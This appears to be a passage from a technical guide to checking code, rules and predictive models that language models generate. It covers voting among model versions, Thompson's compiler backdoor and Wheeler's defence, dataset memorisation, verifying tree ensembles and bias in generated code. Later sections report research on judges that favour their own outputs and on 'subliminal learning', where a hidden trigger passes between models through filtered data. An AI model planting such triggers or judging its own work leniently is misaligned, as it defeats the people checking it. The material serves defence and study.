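| One | 7,830 | Right | Disagreement |
| Two | 4,590 | Wrong | Disagreement |
| Three | 816 | Wrong | Possibly no disagreement |

Of the 13,236 triples that contain the fault, at least 12,420 (94%) would reveal it through a disagreement. In 4,590 of those, a vote would have returned the wrong answer. The inputs must include at least one of the 419, but running 10,000 random inputs is easy because nobody has to work out the expected outputs. Those 10,000 would miss all 419 only about 1.5% of the time.

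These percentages apply to one requirement and one set of models. Ron and colleagues also asked for only one version from each combination of agent system, model and language, so their results don't show how much versions from a single model would vary.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs solved their problem completely. Voting among three versions raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%.

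To judge whether that is a good result, they divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. For example, if independence would have raised the success rate from 88% to 95% and voting raised it to 91%, voting achieved 3/7, or 0.43, of the possible gain. The measured ratio was 0.43 with three versions and barely higher, at 0.44, with five.

The result depended most on whether the versions came from different models.

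| Versions in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two models, languages or prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The best-matched pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems its programs remained in contention for. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. Someone who only wants a reliable program may therefore do better with one version from the best model than with a vote that includes weaker ones.

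Comparing a stronger model's version with a weaker model's can still expose a fault in the stronger model's version, although the checker will spend more time on disagreements where the weaker model was wrong.

Shared failures were more common on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. On these cases, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. A checker should still test the boundaries, but agreement there is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

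Programs that fail on different inputs can also have the same underlying error. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, which was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same root cause. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were.

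It isn't clear whether better models will make more independent mistakes. In this study, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after accounting for models from the same company. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

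Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and job applications, not code. Nogueira and colleagues studied code, counting failures on the same test, but left out the largest frontier models. Until someone repeats the code study with current frontier models, a checker can't assume that the two best models available will make different mistakes.

One way to choose models might be to measure how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took the answers that 38 models gave to open-ended questions and compressed them in pairs. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share many patterns. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, the researchers found that the excess of shared wrong answers on other tests was about half as large for the least similar pairs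 of models as for the most similar pairs. These were also question-answering tests, so the method still needs to be tested on code.

A checker can also require different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed mathematically that versions built by deliberately different methods are likely to behave differently. For example, to find the largest element of a list, one version could scan the list and another could sort it. The request probably has to name the method. Nogueira and colleagues tried one prompt that asked in general terms for unconventional solutions, and it barely changed which inputs the programs failed on.

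### Comparing compilers to find planted code

Programmers had already used a second, separately written program to check one that might be malicious. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler containing hidden code. When it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it inserted a secret way in. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted the same hidden code into the new compiler. Nobody could find the attack by reading the source code of either program, because the hidden code existed only in the compiled compiler.

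David A. Wheeler developed a defence, *diverse double-compiling*, which he published in 2005 and extended in 2009. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source code. The checker also needs a second compiler from a different origin, and then follows these steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
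3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from the first step will usually differ from the suspect one, because two compilers translate the same source code into different machine instructions. But it should behave as the source code specifies, so when it compiles that source code, the result should be an exact copy of the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's addition, the result will differ from it. Wheeler applied the method to GCC and used it to expose a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

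The second compiler can have faults, or even contain malicious code, as long as nothing in it would insert the same addition into the suspect compiler. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read the source code to see whether it is harmless.

Wheeler's comparison covers the whole program, so it would detect even a rare trigger. Two models will almost never write identical programs, so a checker normally has to compare what the versions do on particular inputs. Random inputs would almost certainly miss the 64-bit trigger described earlier. For a small function, a verifier may be able to prove that two versions return the same output for every permitted input. If only one version contained the trigger, the proof would fail, and a solver could then find the number that activates it.

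## Checking generated rules and predictive models

A clinic that wants to predict which patients will miss an appointment can't write a postcondition that defines the correct prediction for each patient. Two patients with the same age, travel distance and attendance record may behave differently, and when they do, any rule based only on those facts will be wrong about one of them. One wrong prediction therefore doesn't show that the rule or model is faulty. The checker has to find out how often it is wrong about the patients it will be used on, and whether most of the errors fall on particular groups.

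Generated models of this kind take several forms. A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches the case determines the output. A *decision tree* is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, ending in leaves that give the predictions. A *scoring table* assigns points to facts about the case and adds them up. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named, human-readable concepts, such as whether a bird has a hooked beak, and then uses them to predict the final output, such as the bird's species.

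### The checker's own data

The checker needs cases that the generator had no access to, with outcomes taken from records of what happened. The simplest method is to hold back a random sample of the clinic's records. If a patient appears several times, that patient's records should all be in the sample or all outside it. Otherwise, the test will partly measure recognition of individual patients.

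A random sample shares the quirks of its period and place, so the checker should also test on data from later months and from another clinic. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the last 20 daily values of the NASDAQ index and asked for the next one. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020 and 1.30% for 2022, which came after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022. Someone who tested only on 2020 would have mistaken memorized values for forecasting skill.

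Each input must also be available when the model makes its prediction. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examines stock datasets where the model must predict the closing price but the inputs include the adjusted closing price. The two are usually almost identical in recent records, so a high score on such a dataset is not evidence that the model can forecast.

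### Sampling error

Suppose an artifact is right on 920 of 1,000 held-out cases. Another 1,000 cases would give a slightly different figure. If the true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n independent cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. Using the measured 0.92 for p gives

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017,

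or 1.7 points either way. For a subgroup of 50 patients, the same formula gives 7.5 points. It is rough there, because 92% of 50 means only four errors. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, puts the subgroup's accuracy between 81% and 97%. The artifact could be much worse for that group than for everyone else, and the test would not show it.

Precision is expensive, because halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. Getting it down to one point at 92% accuracy takes about 2,800. (The 3/n bound for code covers only a run with no failures, which a predictive model will almost never produce.)

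### Whether the generator already knew the dataset

A public dataset makes a poor held-out test, because the generator may have read it during training. Bordt and colleagues developed four tests for this:

- The header test gives the model the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one distinctive value in a row, such as a name.
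- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row.

Nobody can repeatedly guess random measurements, so a model's exact answers are strong evidence that it memorised the data. GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris and Wine, two classic datasets. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that, in two checks from the same software, GPT-4o could name the columns of a heart disease dataset and reproduce some of its fields exactly.

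Memorisation can inflate a model's scores. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, it was right 96% of the time. After they changed names and a few digits that hardly affect the problem, its accuracy fell to 82%, close to the 79% of logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Similar changes made no real difference on datasets that GPT-4 had not memorised.

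In these experiments the language model made each prediction itself. A decision tree with 16 leaves can't store the records of a thousand passengers, so memorisation probably inflates its score less than it inflates the model's. But the generator can still draw on its training data to choose questions and thresholds that work on that dataset.

A model can know a dataset without being able to reproduce its rows verbatim. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) tests for this knowledge with multiple-choice questions in which the model either fills in hidden values or picks the one genuine row out of five. The open-weight models tested reproduced no rows of Adult, a set of census records, but did significantly better than chance on these questions. The researchers found signs of prior knowledge of four of the eight public datasets.

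Beating chance is a weak test because general knowledge can help. For example, a model can infer someone's years of schooling from their level of education. So Silvestri and colleagues repeated the questions on altered copies of each dataset. On Titanic, the models still did fairly well after every column had been reshuffled separately, so part of their success came from knowing which values are common. Their performance fell much further when the copies disguised the names and categories.

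None of these tests can rule out that a generator has seen a dataset, and neither can removing duplicate rows from the training data. Gorla and Puduppully searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model for tables, and found all 753 rows of one test dataset, answers included, under slightly different column names. In another dataset, the task was to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date. They found none of its rows, but they did find 844 entries in unrelated tables that gave the weekday for one sample date. It is safer to test on records that were never public or that were created after the generator was trained.

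### Comparison with simpler models

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial model would score. Gorla and Puduppully found that Tabula-8B was right 94.9% of the time on a stroke prediction dataset. A model that always answers "no stroke" has the same accuracy but never finds a patient at risk. On 65 of 165 datasets, Tabula-8B did no better than always giving the most common answer.

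The checker should then fit a conventional model to the same training data the generator had. Logistic regression is a good start. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, still beat most neural networks designed for tables, while models pretrained on many tables do best on small tables. If a fitted model is clearly more accurate, the generated one needs some other advantage, such as being short enough to read.

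Both models should be tested on the same cases, because the comparison depends only on the cases where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the generated tree gets 920 of 1,000 cases right and logistic regression gets 900. If the tree alone is right on 40 cases and the regression alone on 20, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time between equally good models. If the counts are instead 80 and 60, the accuracies are the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

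### Trees and rules that language models write

Language models can write useful rules when labelled data is very scarce. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B list simple conditions such as "glucose below 140". A program then arranged the conditions into a tree, choosing those that best separated a few labelled examples. Finally, the language model reviewed the prediction at each leaf and could overrule it. The table gives average accuracy on eight public datasets, with two labelled examples per class.

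| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tree assembled from model-written rules | 75.3% |
| Linear model using model-written features | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression | 67.6% |
| Tree fitted by the standard CART algorithm | 63.7% |
| Tree that the language model wrote without data | 62.6% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 58.7% |

The assembled tree's advantage over logistic regression shrinks with more data. On Nursery, a dataset of nursery school applications, the tree scored 76.2% and logistic regression 50.5% with three examples in total. With 48 examples, logistic regression led by 85.5% to 84.0%. On two other datasets, the tree was still ahead by 2.2 and 0.8 points with 32 examples.

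Those last differences are too small to interpret. Most test sets had 100 cases, so an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with new training examples but the same test cases, so averaging doesn't remove that error. The 26-point lead with three examples is much harder to explain by chance. A checker with thousands of labelled cases has little reason to expect a generated tree to beat a fitted one.

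The tree written without data got 94.6% on Iris, far above its average. Silvestri and colleagues had found that three smaller Qwen models had already learned the Iris dataset, so that score is weak evidence of skill. Qiu and colleagues had language models make predictions directly on six newer datasets, where memorisation is less likely to explain the results. Hiding the column and class names cut the models' accuracy by 20 points on average, so the models evidently relied on what the names mean. A misleading column name could therefore produce a sensible-looking rule that is wrong for the data.

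### Listing every rule

A binary decision tree of depth 4 applies at most four tests to a case and has at most 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 leaves. Each leaf is one rule, so a person can read them all, and a computer can check whether the tree meets its requirements in every possible case.

Suppose a lender requires that higher income never lower an applicant's score. A generated decision tree first splits applicants by whether they earn less than $30,000. Below that income, it gives 60 points to people who have held their job for two years and 40 to everyone else. For higher incomes, it gives 50 points to people who owe more than $10,000 and 80 to everyone else. The tree violates the lender's requirement, even though all four rules look reasonable. An applicant who has held a job for two years and owes $12,000 gets 60 points with an income of $29,000 but only 50 with an income of $31,000.

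To find every such fault, the checker writes each leaf as a range of values for each input. For each pair of leaves, a program checks whether two applicants could differ only in income, with the higher-income applicant in the lower-scoring leaf. Sixteen leaves make 120 pairs. If no pair fails, the requirement holds for every applicant, including those unlike anyone in the data. In a scoring table with a separate entry for income, the checker only needs to confirm that the points never fall from one income bracket to the next higher one. Rule lists need more care because each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched.

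A full list of the rules also exposes planted special cases, because a tree that treats one particular customer differently must have a leaf for that customer. But the list doesn't show whether the rules are accurate. If 1,000 held-out cases are spread evenly over 16 leaves, each leaf gets about 62, and an accuracy of 92% on one leaf is uncertain by nearly 7 percentage points. Someone who knows the subject should examine any rule that few cases reach.

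### Solvers for larger ensembles

A boosted-tree model adds up one leaf value from each of perhaps a hundred trees, so there are far too many combinations to list. A solver can still check them all, as it does for code. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applies this method to conventionally trained models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One requirement was that the model not predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep.

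Kumar's simplified example has two trees, and the model predicts sliding if the sum of their outputs is above zero. For groundwater deeper than 5 metres, the first tree gives 0.05 if the shaking is strong and −0.1 if it is weak. The second gives 0.2 within a kilometre of a riverbank or similar open edge, and −0.3 farther away. The solver searches for a case with deep groundwater and a positive sum. It finds 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the requirement fails for strong shaking near the edge.

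The real model had 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. It classified 82.5% of test sites correctly but violated all four of Kumar's requirements. The solver found each violation within a second. One of the requirements was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. Kumar retrained the model with limits on the direction in which three inputs could change the prediction. This guaranteed that requirement but not the others, and accuracy fell to 69.3%.

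The proof for shaking checked each tree separately. If no tree's value falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. Checking the trees one by one took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for the whole model at once. If a tree fails this check, the model may still pass, because a rise in another tree may outweigh the fall.

The 13-point loss of accuracy has two possible explanations. The unrestricted model may have learned patterns peculiar to one earthquake, in which case its 82.5% accuracy would not hold for another. Or the restrictions may have removed real patterns. The test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so the test results can't distinguish between these explanations. Splitting the data by source would require data from another earthquake.

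*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that verification tools usually return either a proof or a single counterexample. A counterexample doesn't show whether a fault affects one applicant in a million or one in ten. The checker can estimate how common the fault is by raising only the income in held-out cases and counting how often the score falls.

The solver's formula is part of the trusted base. Kumar had to match the model's 32-bit rounding in the formula and include a constant that the software stores separately from the trees. Kumar then ran every counterexample through the real model.

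### Concept lists and concept labels

For a concept bottleneck model, a generator may write the list of concepts, label the training images with them, or both. A person can read the list and strike out anything a photograph can't show, such as "migrates in winter". General lists fixed in advance may work better than lists written by language models. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with the general lists across four image models.

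To check the labels, people label a random sample without seeing the generator's answers, and the checker compares the two sets for each concept. Raw agreement can mislead when a concept is rare. Suppose people find a hooked beak in 10 of 100 photographs, the generator also finds 10, and only five are the same. They agree on 90 photographs, but two labellers who each picked 10 at random would agree on 82 on average. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the labels achieve:

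(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Agreement among human labellers gives a baseline for judging a model's labels. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people labelled texts for ambition and envy, and their agreement was 0.75 on a version of kappa for several labellers. A language model then matched their majority label 92% of the time, but only texts with a clear majority were counted, so the result is weak evidence about borderline cases. The checker should also look at which labels the generator confuses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.93 between a model and two authors, and confirms that most disagreements were between closely related categories.

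The accuracy of AI-generated concept labels varies greatly with the method. CUB is a set of bird photographs with human labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ChatGPT assigned concepts to each CUB species, and its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model was right 74.00% of the time when given one photograph at a time with examples of the concept, and 69.46% of the time when given 25 photographs in one grid. CUB's human labels contain many errors, so even a perfect labeller would score below 100%.

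### Whether predictions depend on the concepts

The model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified the species 68.5% of the time, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels. So a concept bottleneck model can predict well even when its concepts are mostly wrong, and its accuracy is not evidence that the concepts match their names.

One cause is *leakage*. The model usually gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and the final step can use small differences in the scores as a code for something else. A score of 0.62 for "hooked beak" might encode "photographed over water", which happens to identify gulls. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that models with machine-made labels had less accurate concepts than those with expert labels and, on some datasets, more leakage.

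The checker can test for this by rounding every score to yes or no before the final step. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the decimals carried extra information, though some drop is expected because rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. Another test replaces the scores with human labels. If the predictions get worse with the human labels, the final step has learned to rely on something other than the named concepts.

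The final step is often a weighted sum, which a checker can read like a scoring table. But the part that recognises the concepts is usually a large neural network whose rules nobody can list.

### Verifying a claim of near-best accuracy

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, uses the example of a seller who offers a buyer a model that is 80% accurate. The buyer can confirm the 80% on a modest sample, but judging whether 80% is good is much harder, because the best possible model might reach 81% or 99%. The buyer can refute a claim of near-best accuracy by fitting a conventional model that does better, but failing to beat the seller's model doesn't confirm the claim.

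*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) examines when a buyer can verify such a claim with less data than the buyer would need to learn a model alone. Buyer and seller first agree on a class of rules, such as all trees of a certain depth. The buyer should accept a rule only if its error rate is within a small margin ε of the lowest in the class. A dishonest seller must have little chance of getting a worse rule accepted, however much computing power it has.

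The task is easy if both sides know that the class contains an almost perfect rule. The buyer then only has to estimate the error of the rule on offer, which takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε². Learning a rule takes at least about d/ε cases, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring constant factors, ε = 0.05 gives 400 cases for checking and 20d for learning, so checking saves data only if d is above 20. It saves none for rules that use a single cut-off on one input, where d is 1.

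A seller whose rule isn't near-perfect has to show that no rule in the class does much better. Suppose the class consists of rules that approve a loan when income reaches some cut-off. The seller points out that 10% of all applicants earn under $40,000 and repay, while another 10% earn $40,000 or more and default. A cut-off of $40,000 or higher wrongly rejects everyone in the first group, and a lower one wrongly approves everyone in the second. Every cut-off is therefore wrong about at least 10% of applicants, and the buyer can check this just by estimating the sizes of the two groups. The $40,000 cut-off is wrong about 20%, so the lowest error any cut-off can achieve is between 10% and 20%.

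Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a buyer can check rules that combine many cut-offs with roughly the square root of the number of examples needed to learn them. For another class of rules, the buyer needs only random labelled examples, but the seller must be able to get the label of any input it chooses. To check the seller's labels, the buyer includes inputs whose labels it already knows in the list it sends the seller, without revealing which they are. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which checking takes almost as much data as learning.

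In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) removed the need for the seller and buyer to exchange messages. Many learning methods run a series of queries on the data, each depending on the earlier answers. The seller publishes the answers along with the model, and any buyer can check them on data from its own customers. Because the published answers fix all the queries in advance, the buyer's data can't influence which queries are run. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 multiplies the data needed for learning by about ten but only doubles the data needed for checking.

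Such a certificate shows that the model is a valid result of a particular learning method on the buyer's data. A language model that writes a tree from general knowledge has not run such a method, so it has no answers to publish. The buyer may not need those answers for a small tree, because a program can search the possible trees for the most accurate one. This search needs only a modest amount of data when there are few possible trees.

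## Errors and biases passed on by the generator

A loan rule can be accurate on held-out records and still reject women it would accept if they were men. A generator can produce such a rule without being asked to discriminate, because it learned from text and code in which sex, race and age often affect decisions, and it can repeat that pattern in an artifact. It can also pass its faults on to the tests, reviews and training data that people use to judge or build the artifact, and a check won't find a fault it shares with the artifact.

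### Social bias in decision code

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a function that picks out people suited to journalism. Each person's description included the relevant facts, degree subject and communication skills, but also gender and religion. The generated function accepted journalism graduates unless they were transgender.

To test for this bias, the checker runs the function on people who are identical except for one protected attribute, such as gender. The test requires only that the results match, so the checker doesn't need to know who is suited to journalism.

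When there are few possible inputs, the checker can try them all. Each person in the example has one of five genders, five religions, two degree subjects and two skill levels, which makes 100 possible people. They form 20 groups of five who differ only in gender. The faulty function gives mixed results only in the ten groups whose members studied journalism. The checker then does the same for religion. If changing one protected attribute at a time never alters a result, changing several together can't either, because any combined change can be made as a series of single changes.

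Ages and incomes have too many possible values to test each one. But in a decision tree or rule list, the result can change only at a threshold, so testing one value from each interval between thresholds is enough. For other programs, the checker can take real records and change the protected attribute in each.

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) did this with functions that GPT-4o wrote for three well-known datasets. It flagged a function if changing the attribute altered the result for more than 10% of the people in the dataset. The table shows the share of functions flagged when GPT-4o could choose which facts to use.

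| Decision | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 21% | Not in the data | 94% |
| Income above $50,000 | 78% | 0% | 99% |
| Reoffending within two years | 74% | 7% | 82% |

When the request required GPT-4o to use every listed fact, the share of credit functions flagged for sex bias rose from 21% to 62%. A simple precaution is therefore to leave protected attributes out of the function's inputs. The 10% threshold is lenient, since a function that changed the result for 9% of applicants would pass. A checker should normally allow no changes unless the requirement calls for the attribute, as a pensioner's discount does for age.

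Code that trains a predictive model may pass on more of the generator's bias than code that makes decisions directly. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, had ten models write both kinds. On average, a protected attribute was an input in about 88% of the training programs and 59% of the if-then functions. The code-writing models could recognise irrelevant facts. For example, Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the protected attributes but only 11% of decoys such as favourite colour. These figures count inputs, and a trained model may give an input almost no weight, so the checker has to train the model and then test it.

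Having the generator reason before it writes code does not reliably reduce bias. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, found that reasoning cut the average share of biased code from 64% to 40% across nine open-weight models. The share fell from 56% to 7% in Qwen3-32B but rose from 60% to 64% in the smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B's score for code quality also fell, from 0.83 to 0.47, so part of its improvement may come from code that does less. Rabbi and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 to think step by step and consider fairness raised the share of biased functions from 61% to 73%.

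A model's fair-sounding reasoning is not evidence that its code is fair. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which the model's reasoning warned against disadvantaging any group, but its code gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

Bias rates measured for particular models go out of date quickly. The four models that Rabbi and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, wrote biased code in 28% to 61% of cases, but all four are obsolete. GPT-5 Mini, which Bui and colleagues included, is newer but well behind the frontier models of late 2026. Testing the generated artifact avoids guessing whether a newer model has improved.

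A function can pass this test and still discriminate through a *proxy*, a permitted input closely related to a protected attribute. For example, a rule that rejects applicants from certain postcodes may exclude mostly one racial group, and changing only the applicant's race would not reveal it. To look for proxies, the checker compares acceptance rates between groups in real records, which must include the protected attribute even though the function never receives it. US employment guidelines treat a rate below four-fifths of the reference group's as a sign of possible discrimination. If a rule accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.75, so someone should find out which inputs cause the difference and whether the job justifies using them.

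### Tests that record mistakes as correct behaviour

Generators can also stereotype the people they invent for tests. *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4o at 0.86 out of 1 for fairness when it wrote functions and 0.75 when it wrote tests. When asked for a test case involving a patient at high risk of HIV, models often made the patient a Black man. If every high-risk patient in a test suite is a Black man, the tests can't show how the function treats other high-risk patients.

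A test based on the code it is meant to check can record the code's mistake as the expected answer, as in the delivery-fee example. A language model that reads the code before writing tests can also make this error. To detect it, the checker can give a new session the requirement and the test inputs, but not the code, and ask for the expected outputs. Any difference from the existing tests needs an explanation.

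Tests written from the requirement alone avoid this circularity, but they can still be wrong. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) had three models write tests from descriptions of Python tasks, and counted a test as valid if a correct reference solution passed it. When Google's Gemma 3.3 wrote each test in one step, only 35% of its tests for one set of tasks were valid.

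Their remedy also starts from the description:

1. The model writes the outline of each test, with the inputs but no expected output.
2. It completes each outline several times, and the most common version becomes the test.
3. Separately, it writes several candidate solutions, reviewing and revising each one.
4. A program runs every test on every solution and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests.
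5. Each group gets a score, the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of solutions in the group. The program keeps only the tests that the top group passes.

A group of four solutions that pass ten tests scores 10 × 2 = 20, which beats a single solution that passes 15. The table shows the share of valid tests at each stage.

| Model and task set | Written in one step | After voting | After cross-checking |
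|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3.3, BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% | 51% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 54% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini, BigCodeBench-Hard | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5 Mini, LBPP | 70% | 77% | 84% |

The improvement is large, but 10% to 16% of the remaining tests are still wrong. The method relies on agreement between tests and solutions from the same model. If the model misreads the requirement in the same way each time, its wrong tests and solutions will agree, and the method may discard the right tests. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, 28 required behaviour that the description didn't specify, and another 15 were based on a misunderstanding of its logic. A person who knows the requirement can catch such errors by reading the expected outputs, which is much less work than writing all the tests.

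### Models that review their own work

A model that reviews code may be too lenient with its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier experiments that found this bias in many popular models, on tasks including translation and mathematical reasoning. The bias grew when a model repeatedly revised its own work, and a model's ability to recognise its own writing contributed to it.

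AI judges differ in how much they favour their own answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of AI judges with those of people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish a bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) noted that there was still no full comparison across model versions, sizes and reasoning abilities.

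A model that prefers its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. With code, a checker can separate these explanations because tests can show which programs are faulty. Suppose the checker gives a model 100 faulty programs that the model wrote and 100 similar ones from another model, without naming the authors. If the model approves 30 of its own and 15 of the others, it is more lenient with its own work. If it were equally lenient with both, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The set should also include sound programs, because a model that rejects everything would show no self-preference but would be useless as a judge.

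Hiding the author's name removes one source of bias, but the judging model may still recognise the style. Using a different model as the judge reduces self-preference, but different models often make the same errors. It is safer to have models suggest possible faults, confirm each one by running the code, and give little weight to a model's approval, whoever wrote the program.

### Training a model on generated data

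When a generator labels the training data for a predictive model, the model also learns the generator's mistakes. Suppose the generator mislabels only one type of insurance claim, which makes up 10% of cases, and the predictive model reproduces the generator's labels perfectly. The predictive model will score 100% against those labels but 90% against the true outcomes. Detecting the difference requires correct labels from another source.

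Generated data can also pass on traits that have no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same starting model, on the remaining lists. The student often came to prefer owls too, though its training data never mentioned an animal.

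Cloud and colleagues found that the preference didn't transfer when teacher and student came from different starting models. Their explanation is that copies of one network respond to training in related ways, so adjusting the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects.

Skills can also transfer. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, and to 59.8% in a modified version of the experiment. A control student, trained on answers from the original model, stayed at about 27%.

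The same researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of requests with women's names and none of those with men's names. So a hidden trigger can pass from one model to another through data that a reviewer has read and found harmless.

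Researchers dispute how easily this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile and depends on low-rank fine-tuning, a training method that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how a network can change. They found no transfer when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as its training, but in only 13% without that instruction. Before training, it named wolves in 9% of its answers.

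Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison after tuning the training speed for each set-up, and they reject the conclusion about low-rank training. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, the most restricted student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. Full training could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. In these experiments, limiting how much a student could change made the transfer stronger, even though such a limit might seem a sensible precaution.

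A teacher model can sometimes pass a preference to a student that started from a different model, though the effect is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students, mostly very small models, and compared them with students trained on neutral data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group. When the models had different designs, 14% did, with a typical gain of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the larger OLMo and Qwen models.

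Using a different starting model protects well when the data are numbers, but less well when they are ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which preferences passed between unrelated models through filtered answers to everyday instructions, probably because the answers kept subtle traces of those preferences.

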